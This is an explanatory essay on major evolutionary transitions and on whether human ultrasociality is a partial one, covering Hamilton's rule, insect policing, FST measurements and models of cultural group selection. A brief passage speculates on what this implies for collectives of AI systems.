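# Human ultrasociality as a partial major evolutionary transition, and what it suggests about AI collectives

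## Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that humans are part way through one

A major evolutionary transition creates a new level of organization or a new way of passing on information. For example, single cells evolved into animals and plants, and solitary insects evolved into colonies with sterile workers. Some biologists and social scientists think human societies have partly made such a transition. People do specialized work, depend on strangers for food and shelter, and punish cheats, but they also have their own children and look after their own interests. On this view, a human society is between a collection of individuals and a single higher-level individual such as an ant colony.

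The evolutionary biologists Szathmáry and Maynard Smith gave the idea of a major transition its standard form in 1995. *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995) noted that animals and plants are more complex than single cells, although theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time and no evidence shows that they generally do. It suggested that a short series of events that changed how living things store and transmit information might account for the increase. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1995) covered those events at book length, from the origin of life to human language.

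Their list has eight entries. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into "fusions", in which things that reproduced separately combine into a larger individual, and "information leaps", which bring a new way of storing or transmitting information.

| Transition on the 1995 list | Kind, according to Robin and colleagues |
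|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules to populations of molecules in compartments | Information leap |
| Independent replicators to chromosomes | Fusion |
| RNA to DNA and the genetic code | Information leap |
| Simple cells such as bacteria to cells with a nucleus | Fusion |
| Asexual to sexual reproduction | Information leap |
| Single cells to plants, animals and fungi | Fusion |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-breeding castes | Fusion |
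| Primate societies to human societies with language | Information leap |

The 1995 list of major transitions includes humans because of language. Their inclusion does not depend on human societies reproducing as units the way beehives do, which nobody had shown. Humans can therefore have gone through a major transition in inheritance without their societies having become individuals.

Biologists call it a transition in individuality when units that once reproduced alone form a new kind of individual and come to reproduce only as parts of it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) also require that conflict within the group be so slight that the whole can be treated as a single organism. A species can meet only one of these conditions. In their classification, *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict within them,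 while social aphids have little conflict but can still breed without their soldiers.

Researchers still dispute whether new individuals and new inheritance systems should both count as major transitions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two often, but not always, arise together. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug", since the history of life involves both how units multiply and what they inherit. *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (Okasha, 2022) would count only new individuals, which excludes the genetic code, the switch from RNA to DNA, sex and language. Okasha argues that "the way information is transmitted" is too unclear a notion to pick out events that are really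 alike. Under this narrower definition, language alone does not count, so a human transition would have to be found in the make-up of human groups.

### From single cells to bodies

The move from single cells to many-celled organisms shows how a transition in individuality works. It begins when a cell divides and the daughter cells stay attached. A clump is harder for a predator to eat, and its members can make better use of substances the cells release. At this point every cell can still do everything, including reproduce.

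The cells then start to differ. In some volvocine algae, which live in small floating colonies, large cells reproduce while small cells beat their whip-like flagella to keep the colony afloat. Specialization is an advantage when returns accelerate, meaning that doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. Two specialists then do better than two cells that each divide their effort between both tasks. Once the cells are specialized enough, none can survive and reproduce alone, and the colony lives or dies as a unit.

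The change also brought a new inheritance system. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, so a dividing skin cell needs some other way to make its daughter cells skin cells too. It does this through epigenetic inheritance, which passes on the settings that switch genes on and off. Both meanings of "major transition" apply here, and this is the sort of case Szathmáry has in mind.

West and colleagues report that cells became permanently dependent on a many-celled body only in lineages where daughter cells stick together after division, so that the whole group is a clone. Slime moulds, which form groups when separate cells gather, have never lost the ability to live as single cells.

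Most lineages that took up group living never became complex organisms like animals or trees. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) cites a count by the biologist Leo Buss, in which 17 of 23 groups of single-celled organisms and their relatives include many-celled forms, but only plants, fungi and animals developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. A human society that cooperates widely without becoming an organism would resemble most of these lineages.

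### Relatedness and selection at several levels

Why would a cell give up reproducing to beat a flagellum? The usual explanation runs through relatedness, which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. By helping a relative to breed, an individual passes on copies of its own genes indirectly. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when selection favours such help:

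*rB* − *C* > 0

Here *r* is relatedness, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Between clones *r* is 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough. Two strangers in a city have a relatedness near zero, so under this rule selection does not favor sacrifices between them. Cooperation between them has to benefit the cooperator directly, for instance because others reward it or punish people who don't cooperate.

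Another way to do the accounting is multilevel selection, which is natural selection acting at once among individuals within groups and among groups. Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight helpers and the other with two. Each member leaves ten offspring, plus one for each helper in the group, minus two if it is a helper itself. In the first group helpers leave 16 offspring each and the rest leave 18; in the second the figures are 10 and 12. The share of helpers falls within both groups, but across the whole population it rises from 50 to about 53 per cent, because the group with eight helpers leaves 164 offspring and the other only 116. Selection among groups depends on the groups staying different. If the young now mix at random, the groups become more alike, and helpers' losses within groups start to outweigh their gains from selection among groups.

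Each method has its supporters, though their disagreement is partly a matter of taste. Birch, in *Social Revolution*, a review of Andrew Bourke's book *Principles of Social Evolution* (2011), explains that the methods divide the same evolutionary change in different ways and agree on its direction if everything is measured correctly. Birch adds that the multilevel method may be easier to apply to humans, because much of what differs between human groups is custom and nobody is sure how to measure "cultural relatedness". Many writers on human societies therefore speak of cultural group selection, in which norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them.

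The measure of a group's success also changes during a transition. Early on, a group succeeds if its members leave many offspring, wherever those offspring end up. Later, it succeeds by producing many new groups, as a honeybee colony does when it swarms. Szathmáry, drawing on earlier work by Okasha, treats this shift as central to the major transitions.

### Bourke's three stages

Bourke divides a transition in individuality into group formation, group maintenance and group transformation. Ants can illustrate all of them, in the account that Heylighen and Campbell give:

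- Formation: daughters put off breeding and stay in the nest to help their mother raise the brood.
- Maintenance: workers eat eggs that their supposedly sterile sisters lay, which keeps the competition to breed from breaking up the colony.
- Transformation: workers and soldiers develop different bodies for different jobs, and selection acts mainly on whole colonies.

Egg-eating is a case of policing, meaning action by group members or institutions that stops individuals gaining at the group's expense.

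Bourke was particularly interested in transformation, which had received much less attention than the question of why animals cooperate at all. As Birch summarizes it, Bourke proposes a feedback loop in which larger groups change their members' interests in ways that favour more complex organization, which in turn allows larger groups. The end product is an individual, which Bourke defines as a stable, physically discrete thing whose interdependent parts work together with little conflict. Birch is not satisfied with that definition, since plants tolerate a surprising amount of internal conflict and survive the loss of major parts. If biologists cannot say exactly what an individual is, they will also find it hard to say how close a human society has come to being one.

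Szathmáry has nevertheless proposed what happened at each stage in humans. In this scheme, groups formed around dangerous scavenging and the first words. They were maintained by grandmothers who helped to raise grandchildren and by a simple early language, then transformed by full grammar and cultural group selection. Most of this is conjecture about events that left few traces.

### What "ultrasociality" means

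The psychologist Donald Campbell brought the word ultrasociality into use in the early 1980s. *Division of labor in complex societies* quotes his 1982 definition of it as the most social kind of animal organization, with full-time division of labour, specialists who gather no food and are fed by others, shared information about food and danger, and self-sacrifice in collective defence. Campbell thought ants and termites had reached this level, as had humans "in several scattered archaic city-states".

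The word "ultrasociality" at first referred to only some human societies. Campbell (1991), in *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders*, had in mind the early civilizations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India, Peru and Mexico, where priests, rulers, craftsmen and often soldiers ate food that other people had grown. Campbell also stressed that "genetic competition among the cooperators" separated these people from ants. A worker ant has almost no prospect of descendants, but a priest and a soldier may both have children, and each may want the state to favour their own.

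Later writers have defined ultrasociality differently. In an endorsement for Hertler, Figueredo and Peñaherrera-Aguirre's *Multilevel Selection*, Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of historical societies, explains human ultrasociality as the capacity to cooperate in huge groups of genetically unrelated individuals. As a general definition, this would exclude ant colonies, which are families. Gowdy (2021), in *The Evolution of Ultrasociality in Humans and Social Insects*, applies the term to societies that manage their own food production from start to finish. That includes farming ants and farming people but excludes hunter-gatherers and, on a strict reading, honeybees.

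Definitions of ultrasociality share a core idea, cooperation with division of labour in very large groups. In this broad sense, ultrasociality describes how a society works but not who reproduces, so a society could be highly ultrasocial without any transition in individuality.

### Four answers about humans

The partial transition claim is that humans have some features of a transition in individuality but lack others, and may have stopped advancing. In an early version, Heylighen and Campbell argued that sterile castes have removed most of the competition to breed inside an insect colony, whereas humans cooperate but still compete, which makes a human "a profoundly ambivalent social animal". They saw the same conflict at each level, between people and their immediate group and between small groups and the city or nation that contains them.

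Other researchers disagree, some because they think humans have gone further and some because they think the comparison is mistaken:

- Humans have already made a transition. The biologist David Sloan Wilson's essay series *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, on the ProSocial World site, calls human evolution "a full-fledged major transition".
- Humans are making one now. Yohay Carmel speculates that whole societies are gradually turning into crude, undeveloped organisms.
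- Humans have stalled. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns raised this possibility in 2007, in a paper whose title put it as a question.
- Humans were never on that road. The biologist Daniel McShea holds that no such transition has happened, is happening or is likely to happen soon, and West and colleagues class humans as failing both of their conditions.

These people do not always mean the same thing by the new individual. Carmel and colleagues describe several candidates. One is a tribe together with its culture, which on one proposal emerged more than half a million years ago. Another is a bundle of cultural traditions, not including the people. Carmel's own candidate is an entire society, and the evidence for it comes from the last 12,000 years. Someone could consistently believe that tribes became individuals of a sort long ago and that modern states never will.

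Biologists also have no agreed scale for measuring how far a transition has progressed. Szathmáry considers whether they could ever have a "transitometer" that would read 20 or 90 per cent, and thinks it may be possible if transitions turn out to behave like phase transitions in physics, such as freezing. For now, the claim that humans are part way through a transition rests on comparing features. Szathmáry thinks humans do not count as a major transition if the standard is a beehive, but do in another sense, given language, shared food and the selection of cultures.

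Calling the human transition "stalled" also assumes that it was heading towards completion, which Okasha objects to taking for granted. Intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable, and a full transition may need rare conditions that cooperation does not help create. If so, humans may have stayed at an intermediate level without anything stopping them, much as slime moulds may have.

The biologist Paul Rainey, whose proposal Carmel and colleagues summarize, thinks humans and AI could together form a higher-level organism, provided that offspring inherit the interactions that affect their fitness. The human case also bears on groups made up only of AI systems. Humans are the best-documented example of intelligent agents who came to depend on one another in very large numbers, and if their groups stopped short of acting as one, other collectives of intelligent agents might too. This inference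 is weaker if separate reproduction and low relatedness held humans back, since copies of a single AI model need not have either.

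## Conditions that organisms and insect colonies meet and human societies do not

Several conditions keep conflict low among the members of an animal body or insect colony. A body starts from one cell and a colony from one founding pair, so the members are close relatives. Most members do not breed. Members stop one another from cheating, and after long specialization they cannot live alone. A lineage can complete a transition in individuality without meeting all of these conditions, but human societies meet very few of them.

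### Starting from one cell or one pair

Because an animal's cells all descend from one fertilized egg, a liver cell loses nothing by leaving reproduction to the eggs or sperm.

In insect colonies a founding pair has a similar effect. Suppose a daughter can either help her mother to raise *B* extra offspring or leave and raise *C* of her own. West and colleagues adapt Hamilton's rule to this choice. Selection favours helping when

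relatedness to siblings × *B* > relatedness to own offspring × *C*

If the mother mates with only one male in her life, both relatednesses are one half and cancel out. The daughter should then help whenever *B* is larger than *C*, which is also when helping gives the colony the most offspring. If the mother has two mates who father equal shares of the young, the daughter's average relatedness to her siblings drops to 3/8, and she should help only if *B* is more than a third larger than *C*. When *B* is larger than *C* by less than that, she does better by leaving, even though the colony would produce more offspring with her help.

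Insect societies with worker castes have evolved only where offspring stayed to help parents that mated for life or reproduced asexually. Females of honeybees and some other species began mating with several males after worker castes had evolved. Many birds and mammals help to raise young that are not their own, but West and colleagues know of no species that came to depend permanently on non-breeding workers while its females had several mates.

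In ants, bees and wasps, a worker is related by 3/4 to her full sisters and by 1/4 to her brothers, which still averages one half. However, *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that the argument depends on workers' eggs replacing the queen's sons and daughters equally. Workers that cannot mate produce only sons, which causes a conflict that policing has to deal with.

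Close relatedness is not enough to complete a transition, as slime moulds show: the cells that gather into one can be very close relatives. Nor do large benefits make up for low relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour helping a distant relative if the benefit is big enough, but the interests of the helper and the group will still conflict whenever the benefit is smaller. This matters for humans, whose cooperation brings very large benefits to people who are barely related.

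A human society does not start from a single pair, though a human family may. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) describe mobile hunter-gatherer societies as open and fluid, with individuals and families moving among residential groups. Even the smallest human societies therefore mix several lines of descent.

### Members that do not breed

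A sterile worker can pass on copies of its genes only by helping relatives that breed. If it shirks, it gains no offspring, and its colony competes less well with other colonies.

Human societies have no sterile castes, unless grandmothers count as non-breeding helpers. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* notes that people have become more specialized in their work but still do not specialize in reproduction.

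This explains the ambivalence that Heylighen and Campbell see in people. Selection among groups can favour those who risk their lives for others, but within each group the cautious tend to have more children. As a result, people have inherited some tendencies that serve the group and others that serve themselves and their families. Heylighen and Campbell compare this with male monkeys of many species, which have separate innate behaviours for dominance and submission and use whichever fits their rank in an encounter.

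The two had earlier believed that only culture could produce self-sacrifice for a group. By 1995 they accepted that genetic selection among groups might have contributed, at least where people all knew one another, but they did not think it had ended the competition. Some competition remains in insects too, as honeybee workers start competing to breed when their colony loses its queen.

Groups can also stop members outbreeding one another without sterile castes. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and both they and their host cells still reproduce. Szathmáry calls a merger of unlike partners "egalitarian" and a transition among similar units, such as the cells of an animal, "fraternal". He argues that fairness in reproduction controls conflict in egalitarian cases. If every member leaves nearly the same number of offspring, none can outbreed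 the others by much. Human customs such as limiting everyone to one spouse could have a similar effect, but people still differ a good deal in how many children they have.

### How honeybees police one another

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Whether natural selection favors other workers tolerating these eggs depends partly on how many mates the queen had.

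Suppose the queen mated with *n* males who fathered equal shares of the workers. Two workers share a quarter of their genes through the queen. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes and gives all of it to each daughter, so workers with the same father also share the half of their genes that came from him. The chance that two workers have the same father is 1/*n*. The relatedness between workers is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). A worker's son receives half of her genes, so another worker's relatedness to him is half as large:

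1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

A worker's relatedness to the queen's son is 1/4 however many mates the queen had, since he has no father. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is also 1/4 when the queen mated with two males.

| Queen's mates | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son | Relatedness to own son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
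| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker gains by eating other workers' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead. The worker would still do best if her own eggs survived, but the other workers have the same reason to eat hers. If few of these eggs survive, laying them is a waste of effort. West and colleagues report that this policing is so efficient in honeybees that selection favours workers that do not try to lay. Multiple mating thus lowers relatedness in the colony but also reduces conflict, because it gives workers a reason to police each other.

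Bumblebee queens typically mate once, so workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. This can lead workers to compete with the queen to produce males. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that most males in this species are workers' sons. In the better-studied *Bombus terrestris*, the queen usually keeps control, but late in the season she and the workers eat eggs and attack one another, and workers sometimes kill her.

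Relatedness only partly explains why workers police each other's egg-laying. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* compares it with the efficiency hypothesis, which holds that workers police because worker egg-laying makes the colony less productive. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of that research, concludes that efficiency also matters.

Policing can also fail where relatedness favours it. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* found that queens had mated with two to four males, yet in one of the two field colonies that had produced males, workers were the mothers of 12 of 18 males. One possible reason is that the nest has many small rooms with a few workers in each, so egg-layers can escape notice. The evidence comes from a single colony, but human societies also have difficulty noticing offenders, on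 a far larger scale.

### Human rules and paid enforcers

People in small groups watch one another and punish rule-breakers, which Heylighen and Campbell compare to insect workers keeping one another sterile. This works as long as everyone is in regular contact, but larger societies also need other methods. Religions teach that an afterlife will reward or punish behaviour that nobody else sees, but in a large population rival beliefs develop and weaken the shared rules. Law depends less on shared belief but requires specialists to enforce it. Heylighen and Campbell note that "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen", so relying on law alone would be impossibly expensive.

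Enforcers' motives also differ between insect colonies and human societies. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg benefits genetically. A police officer works for a wage, so someone has to raise the money, write the rules and check that the officer follows them. Each of these people has private interests, and Heylighen and Campbell see officials' pursuit of their own advantage as a weakness of legal control. They add that citizens spend large sums to have lawyers interpret the rules in their favour.

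Human law also mostly leaves reproduction alone. It punishes theft, violence and broken contracts, but most people remain free to have children and to favour them. Even perfect enforcement of these laws would leave in place the reproductive competition that worker policing suppresses in bees.

Human societies rely heavily on policing to make up for low relatedness, but policing has seldom been enough to complete a major transition. West and colleagues discuss sanctions in partnerships between species. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that cooperate better, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Such sanctions can sustain a lot of cooperation even when the bacteria are unrelated to one another, much as courts and employers do among strangers. But West and colleagues doubt that sanctions suppress enough competition to complete a transition. Theory suggests that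 policing tends to settle at an intermediate level, because once it has stopped most cheating, more policing brings little extra benefit. Within species, policing has played a limited part in past transitions, except in ants, bees and wasps.

### Losing the ability to live alone

Queens of the higher termites cannot feed or rear their own young, and the workers cannot produce any. Once neither can reproduce without the other, neither can leave the colony, and both depend on its success.

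However, dependence does not remove conflict inside the group. Among *Melipona* bees, 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony needs.

West and colleagues test for dependence by asking whether breaking up a particular group would prevent its members from reproducing. The test must specify the group because every animal depends on something. A male lion needs a mate and zebras to eat, but that does not make lions and zebras one individual. Humans are not fully dependent on their societies by this test. A person needs other people but can leave one country and raise children in another, whereas a liver cell cannot leave one body and reproduce in another.

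Modern city-dwellers could hardly feed themselves if trade stopped, and Yohay Carmel has tried to measure this growing "inseparability". But *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that people can become completely dependent on their society without the society becoming able to reproduce as a unit.

Low conflict, too, can be limited to certain activities. Colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* act as a unit when they forage or dispose of refuse, but the queen and workers are in conflict over how many males and females to raise. A human society could likewise be united on defence while its members are in conflict over who inherits land.

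### Stearns's argument that humans have stalled

Stearns (2007) argued in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition* that completing the transition would take strong genetic selection among groups, and that migration and trade both weaken this selection (summarized in Waring and Wood, 2021, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*).

Migration makes groups genetically alike. In the earlier example of two groups of ten, the share of helpers rose to 53 per cent. If the young then spread evenly across both groups, that share falls to about 49 per cent in the next generation.

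Trade makes groups depend on one another. A village that gets its salt from a neighbour suffers if the neighbour fails, so the two tend to prosper or decline together. But selection among groups requires some groups to do well while others do badly.

Blurred boundaries add to the problem, a point Waring and Wood attribute to Szathmáry and the psychologist Selin Kesebir. For selection to act on a group, its members have to stay together long enough for the group's success to affect how many descendants they leave. Heylighen and Campbell note that each ant nest has its own odour, which prevents workers from moving to another nest. Human groups have much vaguer boundaries. Heylighen and Campbell ask, for example, whether an employee still belongs to the firm while watching television at home.

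In *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, the outline of a planned book, Stearns suggests that humans may have been moving from the individual through the family to the larger group, and that farming prevented them from completing the transition because it enlarged groups and lowered relatedness within them. Before farming, people lived in small groups of close relatives. The agricultural revolution, 300 to 500 generations ago, made it possible to live in large, dense groups of distant relatives.

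Relatedness may have started lower, and so fallen less, if hunter-gatherer groups were as open as Townsend and colleagues describe. They also place the obstacle fairly late in human history, but they blame private property and inequality, which revived competition that egalitarian societies had suppressed. In their account, tolerance between human groups let ideas spread, whereas lethal hostility to outsiders isolates chimpanzee communities and gives ideas few chances to pass between them. The mixing that weakens genetic selection among human groups may therefore have helped people become such effective cooperators, which makes it doubtful that the human transition "stalled".

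Stearns's argument is also about genes. Waring and Wood point out that human groups differ more in their culture than in their genes, and that conformity, which has no genetic equivalent, helps selection act on cultural groups. So migration need not stop a transition that depends on culture.

### Szathmáry's two answers

Szathmáry denies that humans have made a transition in the purely biological sense because their families and local groups, unlike beehives, are "too transitory".

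The case that human ultrasociality is a major transition in a broader sense rests on several features it shares with accepted transitions. One is cooperation beyond the family, which may have begun when *Homo erectus* confronted other animals over carcasses. A few people would have achieved nothing, and a large enough group would have gained little from another member. In a group of intermediate size, one more person could make enough difference to justify their own effort, so cooperation could persist without punishment or repeated dealings between the same people.

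Language is another such feature, because it can carry an unlimited variety of information, as genes can, and lets people negotiate who does which job. Ants cannot negotiate their jobs, since feeding and chemical signals early in life determine their caste. Szathmáry also includes food sharing, limits on differences in reproduction, and competition between groups with different customs. Medicine and farming have weakened natural selection on human bodies, so culture is now the main thing that evolves.

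This standard is easier to meet than the one West and colleagues apply, because it does not require conflict to become negligible or people to lose the ability to leave. Szathmáry compares the spread of customs between human groups to a phase of bacterial evolution in which genes often passed from cell to cell. But Szathmáry also argues, when discussing the earliest cells in the same paper, that frequent gene transfer lets selfish genes spread and makes selection among cells ineffective. Customs that move freely between societies could weaken selection among societies in the same way, so Szathmáry's positive answer depends on how well imitation within groups and people's bias towards their own group keep cultures distinct.

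## Models and measurements of selection between cultural groups

Selection between human groups has little effect when the groups are nearly identical. Biologists use FST to measure how much groups differ. It is the share of a population's total variation that lies between groups. FST is 0 when every group has the same mix of traits, and 1 when the groups differ but everyone within a group is alike. Researchers developed it for genes and now also use it for customs and beliefs, so they can compare the scope for selection between groups on genes and on culture.

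### When a costly trait can spread

In the earlier example of two groups of ten, one group has eight helpers and the other has two. Each helper gives up two offspring and adds one to every member's total, including its own.

The gain between groups, *G*, is how many more offspring the average member leaves in a group of only helpers than in a group with none. Here *G* is 18 − 10 = 8. The loss within groups, *L*, is how many fewer offspring a helper leaves than a non-helper in the same group. Here *L* is 2.

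The gain only matters to the extent that groups differ, and the loss only matters to the extent that members of the same group differ. Helpers therefore become more common when

*G* × variation between groups > *L* × variation within groups

FST is the share of variation between groups and 1 − FST is the share within them, so this becomes

*G* / *L* > (1 − FST) / FST

In the example, the share of helpers is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, each 0.3 from the average. The variance between groups is 0.3², or 0.09. Half the population helps, so the total variance is 0.25, FST is 0.36, and the right-hand side is about 1.8. The left-hand side is 4, which is larger, so helping spreads. If migration reduced FST below 0.2, the right-hand side would rise above 4 and helping would decline.

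Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, explain that FST measures how much helpers are grouped with other helpers, as relatedness does among kin in Hamilton's rule. Group members need not share ancestors for this to work, as long as they share the helping trait.

### How much neighbouring groups differ

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. They measured cultural differences using answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. The average FST was about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for culture, so *G* must be at least 199 times *L* for a genetic trait but only 11.5 times *L* for a cultural one.

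A gene for helping that reduces a person's number of offspring by 1 per cent could spread only if groups full of helpers left almost three times as many offspring per person as groups with none. A custom of helping with the same effect could spread if those groups left about 12 per cent more.

The exact ratios depend on which average is used. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, Khan summarizes the research by Bell and colleagues using medians, which gives ratios of 311.5 for genes and 14.15 for culture. Either way, the requirement is much easier for culture to meet.

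In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured cultural differences among the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, four herding peoples in northern Kenya. They also cite genetic data from 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Groups compared | FST | *G* / *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
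| Genes, Congolese ethnic groups (largest value) | 0.002 | 499 |
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.003 | 311.5 |
| Culture, Kenyan clans and territorial sections | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Culture, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 14.15 |
| Culture, Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

Cultural selection thus has much more scope between whole peoples than between the clans within them. It has less scope between ethnic groups that share a country than the Kenyan figures suggest. In the World Values Survey, only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in norms lies between such groups, so the required ratio would be between 49 and 99.

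Genetic selection between groups may have been stronger in the distant past, when populations were smaller and more scattered. The economist Samuel Bowles, who thinks it was important in human evolution, has used a genetic FST of 0.076 for ancestral groups. That value would lower the required ratio to about 12, roughly the same as for cultural selection today. Bell and colleagues doubt that neighbouring groups ever differed so much genetically, since living populations do not, but they admit that nobody knows how Ice Age populations were structured.

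A high cultural FST can also arise without separate groups for selection to act on. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, argue that it can come from gradual change across a landscape. For example, if each village in a long chain has slightly different customs from the next, and a researcher draws a border in the middle and compares the two halves, FST will be well above zero even though the villages on either side of the border are almost the same.

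### Do people cooperate more with culturally similar groups?

If competition between cultural groups shaped people's norms, people should be more willing to help strangers from groups whose customs resemble their own. Handley and Mathew tested this with 759 people from nine clans. They asked about 49 norms to measure cultural differences, and used 16 short stories about strangers to measure willingness to cooperate. In one story, a person could share relief food with a hungry woman. In another, a cow's owner could trust a stranger to sell the cow and bring back the money.

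When the cultural difference between two groups (FST) rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperating nearly halved. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. This fits the theory, since these peoples compete for pasture and water and raid one another's herds.

However, cultural difference and physical distance had a correlation of 0.93 in this sample, so the gradients that Ross and Atkinson describe are hard to rule out. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance after controlling for culture. They add that raiding norms are less correlated with distance, at 0.63, and still predict cooperation best. This helps their case, but they surveyed people at only one time, about imaginary situations, and did not observe any group growing or shrinking because of its norms.

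The Rendille were an exception. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out these norms through deliberation, so people can apparently adjust their norms to suit their interests without one group replacing another.

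Beheim and Bell raise a more basic problem with using FST to predict cooperation. The condition assumes that each additional helper brings the same benefit at the same cost, regardless of how many there already are. This isn't true of many human activities. Two people clearing a snowdrift both gain from a clear road, but each would prefer the other to dig, and the reward for digging is greatest when nobody else will do it. In their model, a higher FST can help or hinder traits that benefit the group, depending on the payoff structure.

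This matters because ultrasociality involves division of labour. A village needs both farmers and smiths. If one village had only farmers and its neighbour only smiths, FST for occupation would be as high as possible, but both villages would be worse off unless they traded. A high FST is therefore more useful for rules everyone should follow than for roles people should divide among themselves.

### Selection among stable sets of norms

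The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have long argued that a custom can help the group without putting the people who follow it at a disadvantage. Suppose a herding society forbids theft from anyone who keeps its rules, and beats and fines thieves. A member who steals will probably lose more than the stolen animal is worth. In a second society, people are allowed to steal from anyone who isn't a relative, and someone who doesn't ends up with fewer animals. In both societies, people benefit from doing what the others do, but people in the first are better off.

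The loss within the group, *L*, disappears once a norm is common and other people enforce it. Selection then only has to act between societies that have settled on different norms. Boyd and Richerson call this selection among equilibria, where an equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by being the only one to change their behavior.

Punishment and conformity can stabilize almost any behaviour, including cruel and wasteful customs. They can explain why people keep to a norm, but not why the norm should benefit the group. Boyd and Richerson explain that benefit by competition between groups.

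Selection between cultural groups requires groups to stay different even though people move between them and copy their neighbours. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups began with one norm and half with another, and each norm brought greater benefits where it was common. People then repeatedly met someone else, who came from another group 2 per cent of the time, and tended to copy that person's norm if it brought greater benefits than their own.

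When people responded only weakly to differences in payoff, the groups grew more alike and relatedness, meaning how well one member's norm predicts another's, fell to about 0.2. In groups this large, relatedness is nearly the same as FST. When people responded strongly, relatedness settled at about 0.8, because anyone who picked up a foreign norm soon did badly with it and returned to the local one. Outside norms therefore disappeared about as fast as they arrived.

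The simulation started with groups that already differed, so it showed that differences can last but not how they arise. Neither norm was better for the group in this version, so it also did not test whether norms that benefit the group spread.

The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, however, found that altruism can evolve less easily through culture than through genes. Genes for helping spread to other groups when helpers migrate, which leaves room at home for other helpers' children. A helpful custom can spread when outsiders copy it, but then nobody leaves, so the people who benefit from it still compete with one another.

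Boyd and colleagues respond that Lehmann and Feldman's models make adaptation too slow compared with the flow of customs between groups, and that some of the models have no stable norms for selection to act on. The disagreement is largely about facts. Boyd and colleagues note that new practices often take over a population in less than a generation, which is evidence of strong copying. But a practice that spreads so easily may also spread between groups, and the theory works only if people copy members of their own group much more readily than members of neighbouring groups.

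### How fast groups replace one another

Better norms spread slowly when they spread only because the groups that have them outlast others. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated the speed from ethnographers' accounts of small warring societies in New Guinea, where between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups died out each generation, depending on the region. They concluded that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

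A rough calculation shows how the spread of a useful custom depends on how often groups without it die out. Suppose these groups have a 10 per cent chance of dying out in each generation, groups with the custom never die out, and the surviving groups of each kind replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The custom then takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to spread from a tenth of the groups to nine-tenths. If the risk of dying out is 30 per cent, it takes about 300 years, and if the risk is 2 per cent, it takes more than 5,000. Real customs would spread more slowly, because groups that have them also die out through bad luck.

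Group extinction could therefore have shaped human societies over the millennia since farming began, but it is much too slow to explain reforms that take a few decades. A group's extinction also seldom meant that all its members died. In New Guinea, most members of a defeated group scattered and joined other groups, where they or their children could take up local customs. This dispersal weakens selection on genes, because the losers' genes survive, but it can still eliminate their customs.

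Norms spread faster when other groups copy them or when people move to groups where life is better, though copying and migration also make the groups more alike.

### Bargaining over institutions

Lehmann also helped develop an explanation that relies less on competition between groups. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann argue that people can negotiate institutions, meaning shared rules and ways of enforcing them, that make cooperation benefit each member. In this kind of model, a group decides how much of its common resources to devote to policing and how much to the work itself. Members prefer different amounts and settle on a compromise.

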